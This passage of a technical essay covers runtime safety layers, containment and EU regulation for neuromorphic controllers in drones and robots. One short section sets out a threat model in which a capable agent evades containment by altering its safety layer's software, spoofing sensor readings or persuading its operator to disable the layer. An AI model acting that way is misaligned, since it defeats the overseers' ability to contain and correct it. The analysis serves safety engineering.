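| Freeze the weights | yes | yes, if learning is off | roughly, because components drift |
| Save and restore the state | yes | yes, including membrane potentials | approximately |
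| Cut the power | yes | yes | yes |
| Find every copy | only with good records | only with good records | only with good records |

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers often have to rely on components they can't verify, including people. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a surgical patient who controls a morphine pump, which has to be safe whatever the patient does.

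Sha describes the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine and a much simpler one, which engineers can check thoroughly, is ready to take over. A monitor predicts the effect of each command and rejects any that might take the machine outside the region where the simple controller could keep it stable. It allows all other commands, even if it can't verify that they are correct. The Boeing 777 uses this principle. Its normal flight software was new and sophisticated, but the backup is based on the control laws of the older 747, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

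*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a tight turn and his F-16 went into a dive. An automatic system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It needed data on the aircraft's motion and the terrain, but not on the pilot's brain activity.

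An outer safety layer can treat a spiking network the same way. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the layer doesn't get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check when that controller changes. The limits therefore still hold if on-chip learning makes the weights drift.

For some properties, limiting a controller's commands is far easier than verifying its network. Gupta and colleagues used a solver to check whether spiking controllers' commands stayed within a safe range, which took over two hours for some small networks. A line of code that limits commands to that range would enforce the same property for a network of any size. The backup controller doesn't always need a safety proof in advance either. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021)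 replace that proof with checks during operation, and prove the whole system safe without using internal information about either controller.

### A height limit with numbers

Suppose a drone must stay below 120 metres. This limit appears in the *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's edition of the EU's technical requirements for drones.

Enforcing a height limit requires checking the drone's climbing speed as well as its height. A drone at 119 metres climbing at 10 metres a second is still below the 120-metre limit, but it can't stop in time. If the backup controller can slow the climb by $a$ metres per second every second, a drone climbing at $v$ metres per second needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. With $a = 5$ and $v = 10$, that is 10 metres, so the backup has to take over by the time the drone reaches 110 metres.

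In practice, there is a delay $\tau$ between the measurement and the moment the backup's command takes effect. The monitor has to assume that the learned controller spends this time accelerating upwards as hard as it can, at a rate $b$. If the height reading can be wrong by $e$, the greatest measured height at which the backup can safely take over is

$$120 - e - \left(v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}b\tau^2\right) - \frac{(v+b\tau)^2}{2a}.$$

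The table uses $a = 5$, $b = 10$ and $e = 2$, and rounds heights down.

| Climb speed | No delay | Delay of 0.2 s | Delay of 0.5 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s | 117.6 m | 115.8 m | 110.8 m |
| 5 m/s | 115.5 m | 111.9 m | 104.2 m |
| 10 m/s | 108.0 m | 101.4 m | 89.2 m |

If the drone is climbing at 10 metres a second and the backup takes 0.2 seconds to act, the drone climbs another 2.2 metres in that time. It is then climbing at 12 metres a second and needs a further 14.4 metres to stop.

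The calculation uses the drone's height and speed and a model of how it moves. It doesn't use the network's spikes, weights or membrane potentials, so the result is the same for a dense controller.

But the model has to be accurate. Suppose an updraught reduces the braking from 5 to 4. If the backup takes over at 101.4 metres, the drone starts to brake at 103.6 metres and reaches 121.6 metres, even if its height reading is perfect. Hobbs and colleagues warn that safety guarantees no longer hold when a machine deviates significantly from its model. Engineers could plan for the weaker braking by having the backup take over at 97.8 metres.

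Larger margins also cause more unnecessary interventions. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single false activation.

### Barrier functions

Switching suddenly between controllers can be rough on a machine, especially if control passes back and forth near the limit. A control barrier function allows a smoother intervention. It is a number $h$ that measures the remaining safety margin and equals zero at the edge of the safe set. The safety layer allows only commands that satisfy

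$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

so the margin has to shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. (The general theory, set out in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), covers uses from car safety systems to robots that walk across stepping stones.)

For a drone that takes climb speeds as commands, $h$ can be the distance to the height limit. The condition then limits the climb speed to at most $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the drone may climb at 10 metres a second when it is 20 metres below the limit, at 2 metres a second when it is 4 metres below, and not at all at the limit. A safety filter passes on any allowed command unchanged and replaces any other with the nearest allowed one. Following this rule at 10 metres a second requires braking at 5 metres per second squared, so a drone with weaker brakes would need a smaller $\alpha$.

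*Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022) tested a related filter on a real drone. The filter simulates what a backup controller would do from the drone's current position and speed, and mixes in more of the backup's command as the safety margin shrinks. In one test, the pilot reached 104 kilometres an hour and tried to fly through an invisible wall, but the filter stopped the drone 1.7 metres short of it. In another, the pilot stopped sending commands at a height of 70 metres. The drone fell until the filter took over and stopped it 1.8 metres above the ground.

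The filter ran 400 times a second on a 10-gram microcontroller, taking about 350 microseconds each time. A separate board that heavy would be impractical on a 27-gram Crazyflie, but a simple height limit could run on the drone's existing flight processor.

Spiking neurons can also be part of the safety layer. In *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) simulated a spacecraft using a safety filter as it approached a target. The filter's commands took effect after 0.05 seconds. When the filter ignored this delay, it briefly violated the barrier condition, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe set. A filter with an added margin avoided the violation but recalculated its command 2,401 times in two minutes.

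Ogri and colleagues then used two leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to decide when to recalculate. One charges when the safety margin gets small, and the other when the current command differs too much from what the main controller would output. This version also satisfied the barrier condition and needed only 142 calculations, of which the safety-margin neuron triggered four. They compared it with filters that recalculate at fixed intervals, so the saving comes from recalculating only when necessary, and a simple threshold might have worked as well as a neuron.

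### Keeping the safety layer separate

Sha requires that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one always runs on time. Both requirements are good reasons to keep the safety filter off the neuromorphic chip. On a Loihi chip, a burst of activity in the learned network would lengthen each time step and could delay a safety filter on the same chip. A conventional autopilot, like the one on the Delft group's drone, is a better place for the filter.

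A small machine may not have room for two computers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, divided one chip into two isolated parts. The neural network runs under Linux in one part, while the other contains the safety monitor and backup controller and handles the sensors and motors. They tested this on an inverted pendulum and a wheeled rover. They warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable, and that designers have to account for the time the two parts take to communicate.

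The safety layer also needs its own measurements. The Delft group's drone estimates its motion with its spiking vision network, and if the safety layer relied on the same estimates, one error could affect both it and the controller. A barometer or distance sensor can provide an independent height reading. A rule such as "stay away from people" is much harder to enforce, because the layer would have to recognise people, which probably requires another learned network.

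Safety limits also don't ensure that a controller performs its task well. The converted Astrobee controller that stopped 0.2 metres from its goal may never have broken a limit.

### Frozen weights and saved states

On a microcontroller, engineers can keep a dense network's weights fixed by storing them in write-protected memory. TrueNorth's weights can't change during operation. Loihi 2 has a learning engine that changes weights according to programmed rules, so engineers can freeze the weights by leaving those rules out. If the controller needs to learn during maintenance, they can block updates afterwards. In the object-recognition system from Hajizada and colleagues, engineers would also have to lock the unused neurons, because the system stores what it learns in them.

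Membrane potentials can still change when the weights are frozen, so a complete saved copy has to include both. On the first Loihi, each of the 128 cores stores its connections, settings and neuron states in 2 megabits of memory, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). The total is 32 megabytes, which would take about two and a half seconds to copy at 100 megabits a second.

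Most controllers need far less. *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes Loihi 2 as using 8-bit weights and neuron states of up to 24 bits. At that precision, a copy of the spiking Crazyflie controller would take about 39 kilobytes if each layer connects only to the next. Engineers could load the copy onto any number of identical chips.

Restoring a saved state in flight is riskier. The old membrane potentials reflect how the drone was moving when the state was saved, which may differ a lot from how it is moving now. Starting from zero isn't ideal either, because this controller's potentials take about half a second to settle. A backup controller should fly the drone during that time. A dense controller without memory could issue a useful command immediately if it still had the recent inputs it needs.

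### Copying analog devices

An engineer can make an approximate copy of a memristor chip by measuring each conductance and programming similar values into another chip. Nanowire networks are harder to copy because nobody designs their wiring. A manufacturer puts a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on a surface, where they settle into a tangle, and electrical signals pass through the junctions where wires cross. Rager and Webster (2023) explain in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* that the wires form a unique arrangement in every device.

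They expect engineers to train such devices with an ordinary computer, which adjusts an extra input signal until the device gives the right answers. Engineers could save that signal exactly, but it would probably work well only on the device it was tuned for, so every replacement would need its own training and tests.

Freezing a nanowire network is also difficult. Electrical signals can change the conductance of its junctions and break or reconnect wires, so using the device may alter it. A safety case would therefore have to rely more on the outer layer, along with regular tests of each device and a digital backup.

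### Cutting the power and finding the copies

Cutting the power stops any of these networks, but the machine may still be moving. For two classes of drone, EASA's rules require a way for the remote pilot to end the flight that is independent of the automatic flight control system. It has to force the drone down and prevent powered sideways movement, and in one of the classes it also has to reduce the effect of the impact. Ignoring air resistance, a one-kilogram drone that fell from 120 metres would hit the ground with almost 1,200 joules of energy. It is usually safer to disconnect the learned controller, let the backup land the drone, and cut the motors only if that fails.

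If engineers discover a dangerous fault in one drone's network, they need to find every other drone with the same network. Digital copies are identical, so a checksum can identify them, but anyone with the file can make more. Many drones sold in the EU must broadcast their serial number, position, height and speed during flight, in a form nearby phones can receive. This identifies the drone but not the network inside, so the manufacturer has to record which version each drone has. EASA lists no such broadcast requirement for its class of drones under 250 grams, which benefit most from small, efficient chips.

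Analog networks are harder to copy, which limits how quickly a faulty one can spread. But a checksum can't identify them, because no two are exactly the same.

### What low power changes

Low power could make a neuromorphic controller harder to contain. It might run for longer on a small battery or on energy it collects from its surroundings, and it might not need a data centre or a network link. Its power use and heat might also be harder to detect. But controllers that use small dense networks already run on milliwatts, so it is unclear how much harder neuromorphic chips would make containment.

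Solar panels add some running time. A panel that converts 15% of full sunlight produces about 15 milliwatts per square centimetre. GAP8, which runs a dense vision network on 86 milliwatts, would need about 6 square centimetres of panel. The neuromorphic chip Speck, which can use as little as 0.7 milliwatts, would need almost none. If indoor light is 500 times weaker, Speck would need about 23 square centimetres. GAP8 would need almost 2,900, which is too much for a small device.

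But GAP8 doesn't have to run continuously. It uses about 0.64 millijoules per frame, so at one frame a second it would draw about as much power as Speck, plus whatever it draws in sleep mode. The neuromorphic chip has a clear advantage only if the device must react within a fraction of a second to a rare event.

Neuromorphic chips also aren't always more efficient than small dense processors. *Design Space Exploration of Hardware Spiking Neurons for Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives TrueNorth's power as 100 milliwatts for a million neurons. That is slightly more than GAP8 uses for its much smaller task.

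Dense controllers can also run without a data centre or network link. GAP8 runs its vision network on board the drone, while the neuromorphic drone from Jiang and colleagues depended on a radio link because its Loihi chips were on the ground. Larger neuromorphic systems could fit in an ordinary room. Loihi 2 systems can have up to 1,152 chips, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. At published values for each chip, a system of that size would have a static power of about 170 to 630 watts, but a workstation with a graphics card uses a similar amount.

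A machine running offline is harder to contain because it can't receive a stop command or a corrected version of the network. For several classes of drone, EASA requires a reliable way to regain a lost link or, if that fails, to end the flight safely. An unattended ground sensor could similarly shut down if it didn't receive a regular renewal signal. These measures work equally well for dense and spiking controllers.

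Detection by power or heat is already impractical for small controllers. Reducing the power of the Crazyflie's navigation board from 64 milliwatts to 1 would change the drone's total by less than 1%, and an inspector would be much more likely to notice the motors or the radio. A hidden sensor that uses 86 milliwatts draws less than a hundredth as much as a 10-watt phone charger. (Tracking models by the computation used to train them doesn't depend on detecting the device.)

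### The case for research on self-assembled hardware

Rager and Webster argue that nanowire hardware needs its own safety research. AI safety researchers work mainly on software, and their methods may not transfer to a device whose physical structure does the computing. Simulating such a device on an ordinary computer is often infeasible at scale, and interpreting even a perfect simulation would require new methods. They also point out that a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing had only one paragraph on misaligned AI. They recommend funding people who already develop the hardware to work on its safety.

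Rager and Webster are also concerned about who could make this hardware. Self-assembled networks might not need the clean rooms and very precise equipment that ordinary chips require. If companies sold kits to researchers and later to hobbyists, governments would find it harder to monitor development. In a forum version of the article, they add that the shift from central computing clusters to small devices gives companies a reason to develop this hardware.

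Rager and Webster discuss the objections that the hardware may develop too slowly to matter, that manufacturing may need specialised laboratories after all, and that no experiment has yet shown a network usefully reorganising itself while running. They mostly reply that progress is uncertain and that forecasters should study it. No training method yet relies only on changing a nanowire network's junctions and wiring, and current networks mainly have short-term memory, which makes long-term self-improvement less likely.

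Their energy comparison is also weak evidence that the technology will spread. They estimate that nanowire networks use about a hundred times less energy per operation than a GPU, but they based the nanowire figure on single electrical pulses and converted between kinds of operation using one test on handwritten digits.

*Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* concludes on its project page that advanced AI is less likely to emerge from nanowire devices than from conventional hardware, because conventional chips have attracted large investments and nanowire devices are still hard to manufacture. It still predicts that neuromorphic chips will be the first choice for specialised low-power devices. Its case for separate research is therefore strongest for small devices that engineers can't copy, freeze or inspect in the usual ways.

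### Controller errors and capable agents

A small controller can be dangerous because it makes mistakes. It may misread a carpet, respond too late or adapt to a broken sensor, but it does not recognise attempts to stop it. A highly capable agent could make plans, write software and understand how its overseers work, and it might try to avoid containment if it had harmful goals.

An outer safety layer offers some protection against both. A proof that the layer keeps a drone below 120 metres covers every possible sequence of commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to machines that use large general-purpose models, and describes this as separating capability from authority. The more capable system controls the machine only until the monitor finds that continuing would be unsafe.

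A capable agent could still cause harm without breaking the limit, for instance by following someone at a height of 20 metres. It might also alter the layer's software or feed it false sensor readings. Auto GCAS has an off switch, which helped pilots to trust it, but an agent that could talk to its operator might persuade them to turn the layer off.

The evidence on neuromorphic controllers is about the mistakes they make. The networks that have flown drones or moved robot arms have at most about 30,000 neurons, and each does one narrow job. The language model that ran on Loihi 2 is much larger but far too weak to be a highly capable agent. Concerns about highly capable agents on neuromorphic hardware rest on arguments about how the technology might develop, and experiments with small controllers can neither confirm those concerns nor rule them out.

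## Compute thresholds, audits and the law

Regulators have to decide which AI systems to examine and what their makers must disclose. Kashif and colleagues argue that the usual ways of doing this fail for neuromorphic systems. Regulators use the number of floating-point operations to gauge a model's capability and risk, but a spiking network performs few of them. Regulators expect to inspect a fixed set of weights, but a neuromorphic chip can change its weights while it runs. They expect developers to declare their training data, but a chip that learns from its surroundings has no fixed dataset.

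The points about weights and data apply mainly to controllers that learn after deployment.

### What the EU's threshold counts

A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition, on numbers stored in the usual computer format for fractions. Kashif and colleagues define FLOPs as operations "per second", which is a speed. Speed is the right kind of measure for rules that restrict exports of fast chips, but the EU AI Act sets its threshold as a total number of operations. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. This presumption does not depend on how few operations per second the finished model needs.

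Most spiking networks get their weights from training on GPUs, where developers can count operations as they do for other networks. With conversion, the total is the operations used to train the original dense network plus those used for any later adjustment. With surrogate gradients, the GPU simulates every time step, so training a network with four steps can take about four times as many operations as training a dense one of the same size. A compute threshold would then be more likely to overstate the network's capability than to understate it.

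A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per weight per token. Dividing the threshold by six times the number of weights gives the number of training tokens needed to reach it.

| Model | Weights | Tokens needed to reach $10^{25}$ operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model run on IBM's NorthPole chip | 3 billion | 560 trillion |
| SpikingBrain, smaller model | 7 billion | 240 trillion |
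| SpikingBrain, larger model | 76 billion | 22 trillion |

The last row assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token. A spiking model of that size could plausibly cross the threshold. If it were trained on GPUs, as SpikingBrain was, a regulator could tell that it had crossed.

Learned controllers fall far below the compute threshold. The spiking Crazyflie controller performs about 17,000 additions and multiply-accumulates per command. Even if its training had taken a billion simulated commands, the total would be around $10^{14}$ operations, one hundred-billionth of the threshold. A dense controller of the same size would also be far below it. The threshold applies only to general-purpose models, which must show "significant generality" under the definition in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a database copy of the law. It therefore doesn't cover a network that only flies a drone,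 however dangerous the drone is.

The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, based on other criteria such as its number of weights or users, and can change the threshold as hardware becomes more efficient.

### NorthPole

Kashif and colleagues' main evidence against counting operations is a test of NorthPole. Sixteen NorthPole cards ran a language model with three billion weights and generated 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. An Nvidia H100 GPU generated 406 tokens a second on 700 watts, so NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy. Kashif and colleagues conclude that thresholds based on operations can't reflect such gains.

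But the model was an ordinary transformer with four-bit weights and activations, and NorthPole doesn't use spikes. Generating one token takes roughly six billion operations, two per weight, on either machine. Kashif and colleagues estimate operations from synaptic events and suggest that NorthPole needed about 100 times fewer, but changing the chip can't reduce the same network's arithmetic that much. NorthPole saves energy mostly by keeping the weights next to the arithmetic circuits and using low-precision numbers.

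NorthPole also only runs networks that developers have already trained elsewhere. The test therefore has no bearing on a threshold for training.

The factor of 73 is generous to NorthPole because it processed 28 pieces of text at once and the GPU processed only one. If the GPU could have processed 28 pieces in the same time and at the same power, the ratio would have been 2.6.

### When the gap would be real

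The argument is much stronger for a large general-purpose model trained from the start on event-driven hardware. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, but Loihi 2 adds integers. Under a literal reading of the Act, almost none of the operations used to train a model entirely on such chips would count, however capable the model was.

The 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations", and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses the same phrase. Lawmakers could easily change this wording to cover spikes, but they would still have to decide how many operations a spike counts as.

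Present systems are very far from needing this. On-chip learning has so far trained small classifiers and final layers. The object learner from Hajizada and colleagues processed 60,000 video frames in its largest test. Even if it had used every weight of 1,300 prototypes at all 20 time steps, it would have produced about two trillion synaptic events. If each event counts as two operations, the total is less than a trillionth of the EU threshold.

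Energy is an obstacle too. Oh and Lee estimate that Loihi 2 uses 23 pJ per synaptic event, which works out to 11.5 pJ per operation. At that rate, $10^{25}$ operations would take about $1.2 \times 10^{14}$ joules, or around 3,600 years for a system that spent a kilowatt on synaptic events alone. An H100 that performs 400 trillion operations a second on 700 watts uses about 1.75 pJ per operation. Developers would therefore save energy by moving to Loihi 2 only if sparsity let them skip more than about 85% of the operations, and they would also need a learning method that works in deep networks at this scale. A better chip could change this, so it makes sense to agree on a method of counting before such a chip exists.

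### Counting synaptic events

A synaptic event does roughly the job of one multiply-accumulate, which regulators already count as two operations. An equivalent total for training on a neuromorphic chip could be

$$C = 2Y + 4N + 5U$$

for $Y$ synaptic events, $N$ neuron updates and $U$ weight changes. Updating a leaky neuron takes about four operations (multiply by the leak, add the input, compare with the threshold, subtract the reset). A learning rule like the one in the object learner takes about five per weight. These multipliers are only a sketch, and other neurons and rules would need different ones. A developer could collect most of the data from Loihi 2's hardware counters.

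It is harder to decide how to count work the chip skips. Suppose a network has a billion connections, takes four time steps per input and has a spike rate of 0.1. There are three ways to count the operations for one input, ignoring neuron updates, and they give quite different totals.

| What the regulator counts | Operations per input |
| --- | --- |
| Synaptic events that occur | 0.8 billion |
| Every connection in the quantised twin | 2 billion |
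| Every connection at every time step, as in a GPU simulation | 8 billion |

Operation counts under existing thresholds include multiplications by zero, because GPUs usually perform them, so the count for the twin is the most comparable. A network that relies on the timing of spikes has no exact twin, but a regulator could use the first and last rows as lower and upper limits. If the upper limit is below the threshold, the choice of conversion doesn't affect the result. If the threshold falls between the limits, the regulator could test what the model can do, since the count was meant to indicate that.

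### The rules in December 2026

Kashif and colleagues list three laws as binding, but only one is in force. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued that same month. The paper also cites a US framework for controlling AI chip exports, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind and not enforce. The risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, which the paper discusses at length, is voluntary.

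The EU has postponed the parts of the AI Act that matter most for controllers, the rules for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, only one of those standards, on how companies manage quality, had appeared by October 2026.

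| EU rules | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Banned uses of AI | in force since February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models, including the compute threshold | in force since August 2025 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification | postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | postponed to 2 August 2028 |
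| Machinery Regulation | applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | due by 2 August 2028 |

Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, a law firm's copy of the relevant articles, lists two conditions that together make an AI system in a product high-risk. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. Under the 2026 amendment, a component whose only purpose is convenience or better performance doesn't have a safety function. A flight controller could still count as a safety component, because the definition also includes parts whose failure endangers people.

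Most of the Act's detailed requirements won't apply directly to robots or drones. The amendment moved machinery to a list of products whose requirements come through their own product laws. Civil aviation, which includes drones, was already on that list. A neuromorphic heart monitor is a medical device, so it would come under the Act's own articles on data, documentation and logging.

### Controllers with fixed weights

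If the weights stay fixed, inspecting them is no harder on a digital neuromorphic chip than on a microcontroller. Kashif and colleagues cite a distinction between audits that only compare inputs with outputs, audits that also examine weights and activations, and audits that also draw on records of how developers built the system. They say all three are hard to carry out on neuromorphic systems, but none is hard for the spiking Crazyflie controller, because an auditor can copy its weights and membrane potentials to an identical chip and its developers have described the training.

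The Act also requires less than the paper implies. Article 11 covers technical documentation. Kashif and colleagues instead cite Article 13 for the duty to document a system's architecture and training, but that article covers information for the organisations that use a system. Neither article obliges a provider to publish weights or explain individual neurons.

Logging is manageable too. Article 12 requires automatic records of events that help to identify risks, but not of every spike, and providers must keep the records for at least six months. If the Delft group's drone flew fast for an hour a day, recording every camera event would take about 100 gigabytes over six months. Those recordings would be enough to replay every flight on a deterministic chip.

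Developers can declare training data in the usual way. For the Delft group's vision network, this data is the recorded flights. The control layer learned in a simulator, so the useful record is the simulator and its settings rather than a dataset. The same is true of a dense controller trained by trial and error.

Analog devices are a real exception, because an auditor would have to test each one individually and repeat the tests as it drifts.

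### Controllers that keep learning

EU law allows for AI systems whose weights change after sale. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the 2026 amendment adds "AI systems that learn from their environment" as a category of expertise for outside assessors. Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

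The main rule, in the European Commission's *Article 43*, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, which means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial, according to a summary by The Art of Service, a compliance vendor. A learning controller can therefore keep its approval, but only if the provider determines in advance how both the system and its performance may change.

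Setting and checking limits on learning is feasible for some learners. The object learner from Hajizada and colleagues only adds prototypes, so a provider could set a maximum number of prototypes and a minimum accuracy on previously learned categories, then check both regularly. This is much harder for a local rule that adjusts every weight. Limiting the weights wouldn't be enough, because a faulty sensor can still cause harmful changes within the limit.

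The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is stricter. It requires manufacturers to prevent changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, including changes made while the machine learns. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Their safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, and the log of safety software versions must cover five years. Manufacturers could probably meet many of these requirements with an outer safety layer whose limits hold even if the controller's weights drift.

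These rules would apply to a commercial version of the plug-inserting robot arm, but not to a drone, because the regulation excludes aircraft. They start on 20 January 2027, according to Cristal Standards' *Understand the new Essential Health and Safety Requirements under the Machinery Regulation*. An outside body must assess machine-learning safety components with self-evolving behaviour, according to a European Parliament summary. It is less clear whether a network that stopped learning before sale counts as self-evolving. Cristal Standards (2025), which publishes guidance for industry, favours a reading based on a system's capabilities rather than only on when it learns, which could cover frozen networks, spiking or dense.

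The postponement creates a gap that Kashif and colleagues don't discuss. A high-risk system already on the market when the new rules start is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later units of the same model, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In early 2028, a company might start selling a heart monitor that learns on the chip. Its weights might change every day while its design, including the learning rule, stays the same. The company could argue that the monitor remains exempt even after it behaves quite differently from the version sold. Regulators might reject that argument, but the text doesn't clearly settle it.

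Kashif and colleagues make a stronger argument about training data. The Act distinguishes training data, which developers use to fit a system's weights, from input data, which the system uses to produce its outputs. When a chip learns during use, one video frame can be both. If that frame shows a passer-by, their image has in effect become training data without anyone asking them.

The learning rule determines how hard this is to document. Only about 1,300 of the object learner's 60,000 frames determined its stored weights, one frame for each prototype. A provider could keep just those frames and delete a prototype if someone objected. With a rule that adjusts many weights after every input, the provider would have to keep every input, and the audit record would become a large archive of images of strangers. Dense networks that learn after deployment have the same problem.

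### Energy and weight changes as measures

Kashif and colleagues propose two replacements for existing measures. One is the energy a chip uses per output on a standard task. They give about 0.0025 mJ for classifying a handwritten digit on Loihi 2, compared with 10 to 30 mJ on a GPU.

Measuring energy would help buyers, but energy is a worse guide to risk than a count of operations. Moving a language model from an H100 to NorthPole cuts its energy per token by a factor of up to 73 and leaves its capabilities about the same. The number of operations also stays the same, as a regulator's measure of the model should. Under a rule based on energy, the same model would appear less risky whenever it ran on a more efficient chip.

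The other proposal is the weight-change ratio, the fraction of weights that a learning rule has modified in some period. Kashif and colleagues say that many chips can raise a flag when a rule changes a weight, so an overseer could watch the ratio without seeing the weights. A sudden rise would show that a supposedly frozen controller had started to learn.

The ratio is a sensible, low-overhead alarm for unexpected learning, but it doesn't measure how large the changes are or what they do. In an object learner with room for 300 prototypes, adding one changes only 0.3% of the weights, but the new prototype can override an older one and make the system forget a category. A rule that changed every weight by a negligible amount would produce a ratio of 100%. The flags also respond only to the chip's learning rules, so they could miss an attacker who loads new weights directly or a memory fault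 that flips a bit. A checksum would catch both in a controller whose weights should be fixed. If the controller is supposed to learn, the overseer also has to repeat the safety tests.

### What NeuroBench measures

In 2023, a group of universities and companies proposed NeuroBench, a set of shared tests for neuromorphic systems. Kashif and colleagues describe how each laboratory had previously chosen its own tasks and reported results in its own units, such as joules per inference or synaptic operations per second. NeuroBench specifies tasks, provides open reference code, and allows both spiking networks and converted dense ones. It reports accuracy, response time, power and energy per sample.

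That would prevent some of the misleading comparisons common in this field. A report of this kind on the Astrobee controller would have to state the lost accuracy alongside the energy saving. Kashif and colleagues want to extend the framework into governance, and it is a good basis for claims about efficiency.

The benchmark measures typical performance on known tasks, so it isn't a safety test. Suppose two drone controllers have the same accuracy, speed and energy use, but one of them swerves dangerously in one flight out of 10,000. A benchmark of 1,000 random flights would miss the fault about nine times out of ten. A safety test would have to search for such failures with deliberately altered inputs and broken sensors, let the controller's commands affect its next inputs, and check that a backup can take over in time. If the controller learns on the chip, the tester would then have to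 let it learn for a while and repeat all the tests.
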